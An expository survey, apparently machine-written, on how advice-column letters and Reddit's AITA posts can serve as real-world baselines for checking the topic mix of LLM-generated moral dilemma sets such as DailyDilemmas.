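# Real-world dilemmas from advice columns, Reddit and assistant conversations as baselines for generated dilemma sets

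## What real conflicts are used to check in generated dilemmas

Researchers who want to know which values a language model favours often give it dilemmas, short stories in which somebody has to give something up whichever option they choose. One dilemma tells researchers little, so they use thousands, and they usually have another language model write them because people write slowly. The writing model's tendencies determine which situations come up and how often, and these may not match the situations people get into. Researchers can check this by comparing the generated dilemmas with real conflicts that people described in letters to advice columns, posts on the discussion site Reddit or conversations with AI assistants.

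Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024), in *DailyDilemmas*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write more than 50,000 dilemmas of daily life and name the values at stake in each. When they sorted those values under Aristotle's virtues, truthfulness made up more than half, with courage at 22% and patience at 12%. These shares alone don't show whether GPT-4 overrepresents honesty. It may lean towards honesty because developers train models to be honest, which is roughly what Chiu and colleagues suspect. Or perhaps half of people's daily dilemmas are about telling the truth. A list of nine ancient virtues may also have few other categories that fit modern everyday problems.

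In a set of generated dilemmas, missing topics are harder to notice than overrepresented ones. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a model asked for 1,000 everyday dilemmas returns 300 about honesty and four about who looks after an ageing parent. Anyone who reads them one at a time, including a trained rater, will find each of them believable. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026), two annotators checked 202 model-written scenarios, and one criterion was whether a human could realistically encounter the situation. All 1,000 dilemmas could meet that criterion whatever their mix of topics. Sorting them by topic would show that few are about parents, but judging whether that is too few requires a set to compare them with. If the model had written none about parents, sorting would not reveal the gap.

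Cleaning up the set can make this worse. Chiu and colleagues dropped every value that appeared in fewer than 100 dilemmas, which is a sensible way to reduce noise but also removes whatever GPT-4 seldom produces. They then drew 80 dilemmas from each of 17 topics, so the final 1,360 are evenly spread by design and can't be used to estimate how often people face each topic.

A ready-made list of values helps a bit in finding gaps. Rakshit and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each of 1,194 scenarios several times, basing each version on a different value from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten. Comparing the first round with the list showed that it leaned heavily towards benevolence and security, so the researchers ran a second round to add more examples of the other values. But the list doesn't include how often each value comes up in people's lives, so it can't show whether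 a value that is rare in the set, such as tradition, is also rare in real life. The values are also so broad that a set could have plenty of dilemmas about benevolence but too few about ageing parents, and a count by value wouldn't reveal the gap.

### The terms

A *value conflict* is a situation in which acting on one value means giving up some of another. For instance, a dinner guest who dislikes the food may have to choose between being honest and sparing the cook's feelings. A *generated dilemma set*, such as DailyDilemmas, is a collection of dilemmas that a language model wrote, usually for testing other models. A *naturally occurring dilemma* is a conflict that a person reported or sought advice about for their own purposes, not because a researcher asked for one. In one post that Chiu and colleagues reprint, a father of two small boys asks what to do because his wife wants him to give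 up his fortnightly game of Dungeons & Dragons.

A *baseline* is a set of real conflicts sorted into categories, with the frequency of each category. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, built one from 369,161 posts on r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The most common of their 29 types, found in 44.2% of posts, is the "relational transgression", in which someone does something that a partner, relative or friend disapproves of.

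Comparing a generated set with a baseline of real conflicts can reveal two kinds of difference. A *missing category* is a kind of conflict that occurs in the baseline but not in the generated set. Yudkin and colleagues found that 12.7% of the AITA posts involved a worry about whether a private feeling was wrong. The prompt behind DailyDilemmas required every item to end in a question about two actions, which leaves very little room for such a worry. A *frequency gap* is a difference in how often a kind of conflict appears in the two sets. If 80 of every 1,000 real conflicts concerned an ageing parent, but only four of every 1,000 generated ones did, the gap would be 7.6 percentage points by simple subtraction, which is the crudest of several ways to measure it.

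Philosophers use the word "dilemma" more strictly than this. Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* that, under the traditional definition, a person has a duty to do each of two things but can do only one. They broaden the definition to include choices where neither act is a duty but one will earn praise and the other blame. This matters for any baseline because the strict definition would probably exclude the father and his game.

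### Sampling situations as well as people

The reasoning behind the comparison comes from research on perception about eighty years ago. The psychologist Egon Brunswik complained that his colleagues chose the people they tested carefully but generalized freely from whatever situations were convenient to set up. He wanted them to sample situations too, at random if possible, from the environment to which they meant to apply their results. He called this *representative design*.

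Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, describe how he tried it himself. In a study from 1944, an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine over four weeks, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she happened to be looking at. This gave 180 situations, and her own life had supplied them. Brunswik's worry about ordinary experiments was that nobody could tell whether a given one resembled the natural run of cases or was "more like a bearded lady at the fringes of reality". Someone who holds 1,000 generated dilemmas and nothing else is in the same position. (Many writers now call this concern "ecological validity". *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* points out that Brunswik used the phrase for something different, the correlation between a cue and the thing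 it indicates.)

In at least one line of research, the way questions were sampled changed the results a lot. Many studies had found that people overestimate how often they are right about general knowledge. In *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, Hoffrage and Hertwig describe a 1991 experiment that drew its questions at random from a defined class, German cities. People answered 71.7% of these questions correctly, with 70.8% confidence. On a set of selected questions, they got 52.9% right with 66.7% confidence. So much of the apparent overconfidence came from the choice of questions. A model's measured preference for honesty could likewise come from the choice of dilemmas, if the test set is full of unusual honesty cases.

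Not all of Brunswik's case carries over to language models. He thought that perception had adapted to its natural environment, so that artificial stimuli would disrupt the very process under study, and it is far from clear what the equivalent claim about a language model would be. The other half of his case needs no such premise. A result holds for the kind of situation that the researcher sampled, and anyone who extends it further owes an argument. (Whether this obliges a test set to match real frequencies is a separate dispute.)

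Moral psychologists have made a related criticism of the dilemmas they use most, especially the trolley problem. In it, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Nguyen and colleagues observe that few people will ever sacrifice a stranger or allocate a kidney, while nearly everyone will deal with awkward in-laws at a wedding or a feud over the workplace fridge. Yudkin and colleagues add that experiments tend to leave out how the people in the story know each other, whereas over 80% of the AITA posts involved an identifiable relationship.

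The trolley problem is deliberately stark, which is defensible because it lets a researcher change one feature and see how people's judgments change. The starkness is a problem only when someone treats the results as a guide to ordinary moral life.

Generated everyday dilemmas are set in places like kitchens and offices instead of on trolley tracks, but they can still keep the trolley problem's format. Each item in DailyDilemmas has three sentences and two options. The AITA posts that Nguyen and colleagues collected average about 400 words, and most mix at least two topics, such as family and money. In real life, working out what the choice is can be a large part of the difficulty, whereas a ready-made dilemma comes with the choice already defined.

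### Which conflicts the results should cover

Representative design needs a defined population to sample from, and Brunswik conceded that his 1944 study didn't have a precise one. The choice of population can affect results even when the sampling is random. Hoffrage and Hertwig describe a study in which Austrian students judged which of two American cities had more inhabitants. When the cities came from all those with more than 200,000 inhabitants, the students were right 72.3% of the time and 70.7% confident. When the cutoff was 400,000, they were right 61.5% of the time and 73.6% confident. Each group had only ten students, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but overconfidence appeared only with the higher cutoff.

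With dilemmas, the *target population*, meaning the whole class of conflicts that a baseline should represent, could be any of these:

- Conflicts people live through, including the ones they never mention to anybody.
- Conflicts people publish. AITA asks for non-violent conflicts that the poster recently had, and the poster must also be willing to let strangers pass judgment.
- Conflicts people bring to an AI assistant, in private and often in the middle of asking for something else, such as help with the wording of a message to a sister.
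- Conflicts an assistant faces when it acts by itself. An assistant that sorts a company's mail and comes across signs of fraud has to do something, even if that something is to carry on sorting.

A baseline for one of these is not automatically a baseline for another. The best-documented comparison is between publishing and living. Yudkin and colleagues asked 510 Americans, a sample that matched the census, to describe an experience that had made them worry about being in the wrong. Across the 29 types, the frequencies correlated with those on AITA at 0.73. That is a strong correlation, and it still left room for the commonest type to differ: relational transgression on the forum, unintended harm in the sample. A researcher who asked only which types are common would get much the same answer from both. One who needed to know which type comes first would not. (Even the survey stops short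 of life as people live it, since each person picked one episode to tell.)

There is a larger gap between dilemmas in which an AI advises a person and those in which it acts alone. In some of the scenarios that Rakshit and colleagues started from, an AI system made the decision. They wanted messages like those people type to ChatGPT, so they prompted GPT-4o to convert these scenarios. In the prompt's worked example, an AI that predicts a failed corn crop becomes a person who has heard that nearby farmers might lose theirs and wonders whether to warn the stores even if prices crash. Replacing the AI with a human decision-maker removes the questions specific to an AI in that position, such as whether anyone authorized it to raise the alarm.

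Chiu and colleagues motivate their dilemma set by the growing number of users who seek guidance from models, which suggests that the relevant conflicts are those people bring to an assistant. However, they checked the set against conflicts that people post publicly on the subreddit AITA. These posts may be a reasonable stand-in for what people bring to an assistant, but that needs to be argued separately.

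### Hard cases for "naturally occurring"

The phrase "naturally occurring" suggests that someone really had the conflict and that nobody wrote it for research. A lot of material meets only one of these conditions.

If someone invents a story about a ruined wedding and posts it on Reddit's AITA forum for attention, it still belongs among the conflicts people publish, because no study prompted it and thousands of people may argue over it. But nobody lived through it, so it shouldn't be used to estimate how often weddings go wrong. The text alone may not show that a post is invented, so a careful researcher will claim only that the baseline describes what appears on the forum. Posts written by a language model are more damaging, because they make the baseline more like the generated dilemmas it is used to check. Older collections are safer in this respect. The posts that Nguyen and colleagues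 gathered end in April 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

Whether a real post is still a useful check after a model or a researcher has reworked it depends on what the reworking changed. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) uses 5,728 posts from four Reddit advice forums, each reworked into a description and two options with their costs and benefits. This format should preserve a post's topic but might drop a third option. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) presents UniMoral, a dataset that includes dilemmas synthesized from posts on five Reddit forums. Posts were discarded before synthesis if they were under 50 words, mentioned Reddit, contained a link, or had been explicitly edited by the writer, so people who came back to add a development are missing.

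Rakshit and colleagues go furthest in rewriting their sources. They gave GPT-4o all of UniMoral's English scenarios, along with other material, and told it to produce messages that "sound like something someone would actually post on Reddit". A natural tone is therefore no evidence that a message came from a real person. A message based on a real post can still be evidence that the situation occurs, but not of which value motivated the person, because the prompt asked for a different motivation in each version. The messages also don't show how often a situation occurs, because 1,194 scenarios were turned into 4,941 messages, about four each.

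A dilemma that a model generates from a real sentence has an even weaker claim to being real, and it counts as generated because the model supplies the conflict. Chiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 short descriptions of actions as *seeds*, or starting points, taken from a collection that draws on what people had written on Reddit. From the seed "staying at a stable job", GPT-4 wrote a story about an employee who discovers that a drug company is hiding harmful side effects and must decide whether to expose it. From a seed about phoning ahead to book a table at a fine restaurant, it wrote a dilemma about whether to lie about an anniversary to get better service. None of the five seeds printed with the results mentions telling the truth, but three of the five dilemmas are about whether to do so. Five chosen examples can't show how common this is among the 50,000 dilemmas, but they do show that a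 real seed doesn't guarantee a real conflict.

Assistant conversations also include hypothetical dilemmas, as when a student types the trolley problem into a chatbot. Her request is real, but she isn't facing that conflict herself. Messages like hers belong in a study of what people ask assistants, preferably under their own label. They should be left out of a study of the conflicts people need help with, because a few thousand of them would make the trolley problem look like a common real-life conflict.

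## Advice columns as a record of everyday conflicts

Newspaper advice columns are the oldest large source of naturally occurring dilemmas. A London newspaper printed what may have been the first advice column in 1691, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. Readers have written in about family quarrels and romantic doubts ever since, and many of the columns are now in searchable archives. But several people handle a letter before a researcher can count it, and each of them affects how the counts should be interpreted.

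### From letter to data

Letters to advice columns come from people who chose to write, and each letter gives one side of the story. *Newspaper advice columns as a mental health resource* (Dibner, 1974) found that the writers blamed other people for their problems and didn't see themselves as needing to change. This affects how a researcher labels the conflict. When two sisters quarrel, the letter is one sister's complaint about the other, so it may look like a report of bad behaviour even if both had something to lose. Dibner also found that some people wrote to get psychological information or to express an opinion, and those letters may not contain a dilemma.

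An editor or columnist then picks which letters to print. Dear Abby, the longest-running American column, received more than 55,000 letters in 1990, according to the Jewish Women's Archive's *Ann Landers*. Its online archive, which starts in 1996, has at least 700 printed letters for each year, according to UMass Boston's *The Search for Advice*. These counts suggest that about one letter in 80 was printed, although they come from different years and some of the mail probably didn't ask for advice. Online columns may have more room. In *Daniel M. Lavery on the Reckless Optimism of Advice Columnists*, Lavery recalls answering about forty questions a week for the online magazine Slate, or some 2,000 a year.

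The editor can also shorten a letter or merge it with a similar one, and readers of the printed version usually can't tell. Ohkubo (2022), *コロナの時代の人生相談* (roughly, "Life advice in the age of Covid"), studies the column that the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun has run since 1914. The six letters it reprints are each a single paragraph of about the same length. People in distress don't naturally write to a fixed length, so somebody probably trimmed them. Background and side issues are the easiest things to cut, but they may have shown that a second or third value was at stake.

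The columnist's answer adds another person's view of the conflict. In one of Ohkubo's examples, a man whose job had kept him away from his family for over ten years complained that his wife wouldn't let him come home because she feared infection. The sociologist who replied suggested that the couple's affection had gone before the virus arrived. A coder who read only the letter would probably classify it as a disagreement about health risks, but might choose failing marriages after reading the reply.

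*Marital Problem and Its Transition* (2002) follows the Yomiuri advice column through the decades after the war and looks for cases where something troubled the letter writer but the adviser didn't consider it a problem. It uses changes in these disagreements as evidence of changing ideas about marriage. For a baseline of conflicts, though, it is safer to code the letter by itself and store the reply separately, because the reply shows what worried the columnist.

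The columns available to researchers also depend on what someone has managed to digitize. The online magazine The Pudding collected Dear Abby columns from the 1950s to 2017 for an essay on the column, but dropped everything before the mid-1980s because the older columns were hard to convert into structured text. In the version that mac-stat's *dear abby codebook* describes, each record has the column's date, headline and question text, with a link to the page where the answer appeared.

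### What researchers have done with the archives

The Pudding's *30 Years of American Anxieties* (2018) draws on more than 20,000 printed letters. The Pudding's staff chose three subjects (sex, religion and LGBTQ issues), found letters about each using lists of keywords, and sorted them into narrower categories. They also searched for letters about particular people, such as parents, children, friends and bosses. They mapped these letters with t-SNE, which places texts with similar wording close together, and named the groups by hand.

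Some worries came up steadily across the decades, including dating, virginity and marriage to someone of another religion. Fear of HIV was common in the 1980s but later faded, while letters about sexual abuse, pornography and transgender issues became more frequent.

These results are useful as history, but they don't provide a baseline. Because the staff chose the three subjects in advance, the essay doesn't give the share of all letters that were about, for example, money or an ageing parent. A researcher who wanted such figures would have to recode the 20,000 letters with a scheme that covered everything in them.

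Dear Abby is also one of four sources for a dataset that language researchers use a lot. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, collected about 104,000 one-sentence "situations" and paid crowd workers to write 292,000 rules of thumb about them, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." (Chiu and colleagues took the seeds for DailyDilemmas from this collection.) The situations came from these places:

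| Source | Situations | What the researchers took |
|---|---|---|
| r/confessions, a Reddit forum for personal confessions | 32,000 | Post titles |
| AITA | 30,000 | Post titles, without the opening "AITA for" |
| ROCStories, a research collection of five-sentence stories | 30,000 | Single sentences likely to refer to two people |
| Dear Abby | 12,000 | Column headlines |

The Dear Abby part of the dataset in the last row contains only headlines, with no letters or replies, although *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), which reuses the dataset, describes it as containing questions and advice. Forbes and colleagues filtered out announcements and holiday greetings, but not all the remaining headlines describe conflicts. One of the five they print as a random sample is "Planning Helps Students Get Good Letter of Recommendation."

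A headline also leaves crowd workers a lot to fill in. For "Pushy Party Guests Make Themselves Too Much at Home," one rule that workers wrote was about owning up to breaking something, though the headline doesn't mention anything being broken. The letter may have mentioned it, but the workers hadn't seen the letter.

The mix of sources doesn't reflect how often these situations occur in real life, either. Forbes and colleagues wanted similar numbers from each source but ran out of Dear Abby headlines at 12,000. The 30,000 ROCStories sentences come from short stories that people wrote for a research project, although Forbes and colleagues describe all 104,000 items as real-life situations. This makes the ROCStories sentences unsuitable for a set of naturally occurring dilemmas.

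Researchers who test language models as advisers use readers' letters as test questions and the columnist's replies as the human standard. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) drew on The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's answers slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

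One newspaper selected all 50 dilemmas, so the result may not extend to the problems it turns down. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, drew 50 questions at random from ten well-known columns. This gives a better sample of printed letters, but it still excludes those that editors chose not to print.

Another weakness of published letters as test questions is that a model may have been trained on the letters and their answers. Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, also tested GPT-4 on letters to The Ethicist. One of them told Knowledge at Wharton that they used only letters from the previous three or four months so that the letters couldn't have been in the model's training data. The problem is milder when letters serve as a baseline, because the model isn't asked to answer them.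 Still, a model trained on decades of Dear Abby might write dilemmas that resemble it, and a close match would then be weaker evidence that the generated set resembles real-life dilemmas.

### What selection does to the counts

The Yomiuri column provides the clearest evidence of how editors choose letters. Ohkubo found that 74 of the letters printed between April 2020 and August 2021, about 14%, mentioned Covid. The monthly count jumped to nine in June 2020 and then stayed roughly level, while infections in Japan came in larger and larger waves.

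Ohkubo's explanation is that the newspaper avoids printing similar letters close together. One of the column's advisers has written that he had heard this, and that the paper also tries for a wide spread of ages and sexes. This evidence is second-hand, and people may instead have got used to the pandemic and written about it less. The number of letters received would show which explanation is right, but the newspaper doesn't publish it. Ohkubo concludes that the printed letters can show the variety of Covid problems, but leaves open whether the number of letters sent in was rising.

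A rule against printing similar letters would make common conflicts look rarer than they are and rare ones more common. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a newspaper receives 300 letters about mothers-in-law and three about a neighbour's drum kit. If the editor prints four about mothers-in-law and one about drums, a ratio of 100 to 1 becomes 4 to 1. A researcher could still use the column to find categories missing from a generated set, since rare conflicts do appear in it, but comparisons of how often each conflict occurs would be much less reliable.

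Editors may also favour strange letters because they are fun to read. The Pudding's article opens with a husband who prefers his new pet monkey's company to sleeping with his wife, and it notes that eyebrow-raising letters are common in the column. We can't tell from the printed letters alone how much more common they are in the column than in the mail it receives.

A letter also has to suit the people who answer it. Ohkubo lists several Covid letters from people who had lost a job or closed a business. He observes that the letters people send to the column, and those it prints, present such losses more as emotional suffering than as money trouble, which is why psychiatrists and novelists can reply to them. Many people must have had money trouble as well. If a generated set had many more dilemmas about unpaid rent than this column, the more likely reason would be that the column underrepresents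 them, not that the generated set has too many.

### Who writes in, and when

Women seem to write most of the letters, although the evidence for Dear Abby is thin. The Pudding estimates that about two-thirds of the column's writers are women, based on a 1980s survey about infidelity in which about 70% of respondents were women. The people who answered that survey may differ from those who write in for advice. The Yomiuri prints each writer's age and sex. Women wrote 35 of the 41 Covid letters that Ohkubo lists for 2020, even though the paper reportedly looks for a spread. With these details, a researcher can count men's and women's letters separately and weight them to match the population. Weighting corrects for who got into print, but it can't recover the kinds of problem that men never wrote in about.

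Social class is harder to check. *The Bourgeois Morality of ‘The Ethicist’*, a 2024 opinion piece in Current Affairs, argues that the column is full of problems that arise only for people with a certain amount of money and that don't touch the major injustices of the time. The piece doesn't count letters, and some letters from the column's earlier years, under Randy Cohen, don't fit the description very well. In *Three Letters (to an Ethicist)*, Cohen lists one from a police officer who handled phone calls about people who had just been arrested and another from someone who had watched a mother slap her crying child on the subway. The charge is plausible for a New York Times column, but somebody would have to code the letters to establish it.

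The mix of people who write to advice columns can also change from one era to another. Kanervo, Jones and White, in *One Hundred Years of Advice*, compared Dear Abby in the early 1990s with Dorothy Dix's columns from the 1940s. Dix, the most widely read columnist of her day, heard from teenagers, young adults and middle-aged people who wanted help with relationships. Abby's correspondents were more often retired people and grandparents, many of whom wrote to give advice instead of asking for it. Some didn't discuss a personal problem, like the reader who reminisced about watching Charles Lindbergh take off from a field in Mississippi. The researchers read a fairly small number of columns and did no formal count, so their comparison is better evidence that the two columns differed than of how much.

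One of its examples shows how much the choice of period can matter. Dix was more likely to hear from children having to support their ageing parents, while Abby was more likely to hear from ageing parents struggling to support their adult children. A generated set with few dilemmas about supporting a parent would look deficient next to Dix's column but perhaps normal next to Abby's.

The words people use to describe their problems also change. In a student poster based on 24,064 Dear Abby columns from 1964 to 2026, Blakeley (2026) found that the share containing at least one psychological term rose over time. A Dear Abby column includes the reply, so some of the new vocabulary may be the columnist's. Either way, keyword-based coding would count more conflicts about mental health in recent columns even if the underlying conflicts were the same.

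### What columns can still contribute

Advice columns are still useful for finding categories of dilemma that a generated set lacks, partly because they span decades. A worry that appears in columns from the 1960s, the 1990s and the 2020s is unlikely to be a passing fashion, so its complete absence from a large generated set needs an explanation.

Older letters, like older Reddit posts, also have the advantage that no language model could have shaped them. This is true of all the letters in The Pudding's collection, which ends in 2017. Blakeley's collection continues into 2026, and people could have written some of its latest letters with a chatbot's help. Every column has a publication date, so a researcher can exclude those published after 2021.

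## What people bring to Reddit's judgment and advice forums

A newspaper prints a small share of the letters it receives, but anyone with a Reddit account can post a conflict, and the post normally stays up unless it breaks the forum's rules. Researchers therefore have many more conflicts to study. Yudkin and colleagues, for example, used 369,161 AITA posts. To count what the posts contain, researchers need a *coding scheme*, a list of categories with rules for applying them. They have tried several on AITA and arrived at quite different descriptions of the forum.

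### How a post gets its verdict

An AITA post has a title and a description of the situation. The title must begin with "AITA" or, if the poster hasn't acted yet, "WIBTA" ("Would I be the asshole?"). Commenters who want to pass judgment include one of five codes. The last column below shows how often commenters used each code in a sample of about 52,000 judgments from *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021). *SCRUPLES* describes a dataset for training models to predict whom a community will blame.

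| Code | Stands for | Who is in the wrong | Share of judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | Not the asshole | The other person | 54.4% |
| YTA | You're the asshole | The poster | 29.8% |
| NAH | No assholes here | Nobody | 8.9% |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | Everybody | 4.8% |
| INFO | More information needed | Can't tell yet | 2.1% |

Users also vote comments up or down. After 18 hours, a bot labels the post with the code from the highest-scoring comment, and this becomes the official verdict. In one thread that Nguyen and colleagues reprint, a woman whose husband is black asks whether she can keep her marriage secret from her racist family. He expects her to tell them. The top comment sided with him, so the verdict was YTA, although another commenter blamed only the family. The verdict doesn't show how divided readers were, so Lourie and colleagues kept the count for every code.

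Even the full counts don't measure independent opinions, because commenters can read each other's verdicts before giving their own. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026), people judged AITA dilemmas, and some were then shown what share of Reddit users had disagreed. In that group, 15.9% of judgments weakened (the person changed sides or became less confident), compared with 5.3% among people who learned nothing about other users' views. Such influence is a problem for studies of blame, but less of one for a baseline of conflicts, which needs only the posts.

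The forum's rules affect the baseline. Nguyen and colleagues note that AITA bans posts about violence, revenge, reproductive autonomy and conflicts with large social groups. If a generated set contains dilemmas about abortion and AITA has none, we can't tell from the comparison how often people face them.

### Early attempts to describe the posts

SCRUPLES contains 32,766 anecdotes from AITA with 626,714 judgments, all from November 2018 to April 2019. Posters often edit their text after reading the comments, so Lourie and colleagues recovered the original wording from a copy that a bot saves in each thread, and dropped posts that had no such copy. When they checked 625 posts by hand, 56.2% were unusable, for instance because someone had deleted them or a moderator had written them. The number of posts on a forum is therefore a poor guide to the number of conflicts.

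The dataset is good for studying who gets blamed. For example, one poster shut the door on an insurance salesman before he could speak, and all seven commenters who voted took the poster's side. The dataset gives much less information about what the conflicts concern. Lourie and colleagues automatically sorted short phrases describing what each poster had done into five groups, and the most typical words of one group were "friend, getting, girl, upset, ex". This shows that relationships are a major topic on AITA, but not what share of posts concern any particular problem.

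A second part of SCRUPLES, called "Dilemmas", consists of 10,000 randomly matched pairs of actions, and crowd workers picked the less ethical action in each pair. One example pairs asking a family to keep their toddler quiet in a library with putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Both actions come from real posts, but nobody had to choose between them, so the name "Dilemmas" could mislead someone looking for a baseline.

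### Forty-seven topics

Nguyen and colleagues set out to sort the forum's posts by subject. Six of them first labelled 20 posts each in their own words, but they agreed only about 30% of the time. Most posts also seemed to need several labels, which might name the people involved, an event such as a wedding, or a theme such as jealousy or dishonesty.

They then used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical method for finding groups of words that tend to occur together. LDA ignores word order and treats each post as a mixture of clusters, each with its own typical vocabulary. A post with the words "car", "gas" and "driver" probably draws on one cluster, and if it also has "pay" and "money", it probably draws on a second. The algorithm searches for the clusters that best account for the words in the whole collection. It then gives each post *d* a probability *p*(*k* | *d*) for each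 cluster *k*, which is roughly the share of the post that belongs to that cluster.

A standard measure of fit pointed to about 40 clusters for the 102,998 posts written before 2020, but several of those clusters were very large and had uninformative keywords, so the team chose 70. Three team members then looked at each cluster's top ten words and six of its posts, and each suggested a name. All three chose the same word for 17 clusters and near-synonyms for another 41. They agreed on names for nine more after discussion and gave up on naming the other three. After they merged clusters with the same name, 47 topics remained, covering 93.5% of the posts.

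The team sorted the topics into five loose groups:

- *identities*, meaning people and their relationships
- *events*, which happen once
- *processes*, which go on or recur (sex is here, because most posts about it concern a couple's continuing sex life)
- *aspects*, meaning the manner in which something happens
- *things*, which takes in everything else.

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 285 crowd workers to test whether the topic names made sense to outsiders. For each post, workers ticked whichever of its four most probable topics fitted, or "none of the above". For posts from 2020, which LDA wasn't trained on, 59.2% of answers included the most probable topic and 81.9% included at least one of the top two. To check whether workers were ticking whatever they were offered, the team also ran a version in which two of the four topics were random. Workers ticked each random topic only about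 8% of the time.

The jump from 59.2% to 81.9% is the main evidence that most posts combine at least two topics, and the team then described every post by a pair of topics. Of the 1,081 possible pairs, 259 had at least 100 posts and only 33 had none. Pairs give a stricter check on a generated set than single topics do. A model might write the right number of dilemmas about family and about money, but hardly any that involve both, such as lending money to a brother.

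A topic's share of posts depends heavily on how finely the scheme divides the subject. When we add up the clusters that Nguyen and colleagues list, communication is the main topic of 9.5% of posts, relationships of 8.3% and family of 3.5%. Yudkin and colleagues grouped a later, overlapping collection of AITA posts with a different algorithm and put family at 21%. The sixfold gap probably comes from the schemes, because Nguyen and colleagues' 47 topics include separate ones for marriage, children, babies and weddings, and "family" covers only what is left. A generated set in which 10% of dilemmas were about family would have too many by the first count and too few by the second. Researchers can compare a generated set with the forum's posts only if they sort both with the same scheme.

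### Twenty-nine kinds of conflict

Yudkin and colleagues classified posts by what someone may have done wrong. Three of them read about 400 posts, drafted categories with definitions, and revised the list while coding another 100. The final list had 29 dilemma types, which they grouped into six themes to make it easier to read.

| Theme | Dilemma types |
|---|---|
| Fairness and proportionality | Procedural fairness, distributive fairness, reciprocal fairness, behavioural underreaction, behavioural overreaction |
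| Feelings | Private feeling, emotional underreaction, emotional overreaction |
| Harm and offence | Unintended harm, intentional harm, allowed harm, risked harm |
| Honesty | Concealment, revelation, misrepresentation, reporting to authority, not reporting to authority, secret violation, cheating |
| Relational obligation | Relational omission, relational transgression, relational demand, relational prohibition, broken promise |
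| Social norms | Public transgression, stealing, privacy violation, rudeness, judgmentalness |

Some of the distinctions are subtle. The post that best fits procedural fairness is about skipping a line, and the one that best fits distributive fairness is about splitting the rent. Someone who takes a housemate's clothes out of the washing machine and doesn't hang them up may be guilty of a relational omission, because the housemate expected them to be hung up. Someone who expects his girlfriend to lint-roll his jacket is making a relational demand.

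Next, 1,227 online participants labelled 5,090 posts, and at least three people read nearly every post. They ticked an average of 2.76 types per post. They almost never chose "other", which suggests that the list leaves out little of what is on the forum.

The researchers also report that at least two readers agreed on at least one type for 88.2% of posts. Chance could account for much of this agreement. If three people each ticked three of the 29 types at random, at least two of them would share a type about two-thirds of the time.

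Yudkin and colleagues labeled the remaining 364,071 posts with a classifier, which they built by training the language model RoBERTa on the human labels. On posts held back from training, the classifier's scores correlated with the readers' combined ratings at 0.51 on average across the six themes. One reader's ratings correlated with those of the other readers at 0.58. The classifier therefore did almost as well as a single reader, though one reader's ratings only moderately predicted the others'.

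The classifier scores each post for each type, and a post counts as having a type if its score passes that type's cutoff. The researchers chose the cutoffs that best balanced false alarms against misses on the labelled posts. Those posts weren't representative of the forum, because the researchers had drawn equal numbers from posts judged wrong, posts judged not wrong and posts that split the readers. The frequencies below are therefore estimates, and small differences between them shouldn't carry much weight.

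| Dilemma type | What the person may have done | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Relational transgression | Did something that a partner, relative or friend disapproves of | 44.2% |
| Behavioural overreaction | Reacted too strongly to what someone did | 35.7% |
| Relational omission | Didn't do what the other person wanted or expected | 24.0% |
| Unintended harm | Hurt or offended someone by accident | 22.9% |
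| Rudeness | Was impolite | 21.2% |
| Revelation | Told someone a hurtful truth | 14.3% |
| Private feeling | Had a feeling that might be wrong, without showing it | 12.7% |
| Broken promise | Went back on a commitment | 9.0% |
| Judgmentalness | Passed judgment on someone | 8.7% |
| Privacy violation | Intruded on someone's privacy | 2.3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one post can contain several types. Thirteen of the 29 types appear in over 10% of posts. Even the rarest appears in 1.2% of posts (more than 4,000), so if a large generated set has no example of some type, that is unlikely to be because people rarely post about it.

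The types of dilemma that readers condemn most aren't the most common ones. Cheating drew the harshest judgments, with 45.3% of the weighted vote going against the person who did it. Misrepresentation came next at 43.2%, ahead of intentional harm at 39.2%. Relational omission, the third most common type in the table, drew only 23.6%. People often worry about saying no to a relative, and strangers usually tell them it was fine. This suggests another possible reason why GPT-4 wrote so much about truthfulness in DailyDilemmas. A model asked for a moral dilemma may produce the kind of act that people condemn instead of the kind they most often worry about.

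The mix of dilemma types also depends on who is involved. Yudkin and colleagues found more relational omissions in posts about mothers and more relational demands in posts about boyfriends. Posts about more distant relationships were more likely to involve reporting someone to an authority or following a procedure correctly. A generated set whose characters are mostly colleagues would therefore probably differ from AITA in its types of conflict, even if the model that wrote it didn't favor any value.

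### What a moral foundations count would miss

Many researchers would code these posts with *moral foundations theory* instead. The theory sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds, usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It is convenient for large collections because psychologists have compiled dictionaries of words associated with each foundation, which a program can use to score posts quickly.

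Yudkin and colleagues scored every post with one of these dictionaries and compared the results with their own types. Some types correlated weakly with the foundation one would expect. The correlation was 0.29 between distributive fairness and the fairness foundation, and 0.17 between allowed harm and the harm foundation (also called care). But six types had correlations below 0.1 with every foundation: misrepresentation, private feeling, privacy violation, secret violation, relational omission and relational demand.

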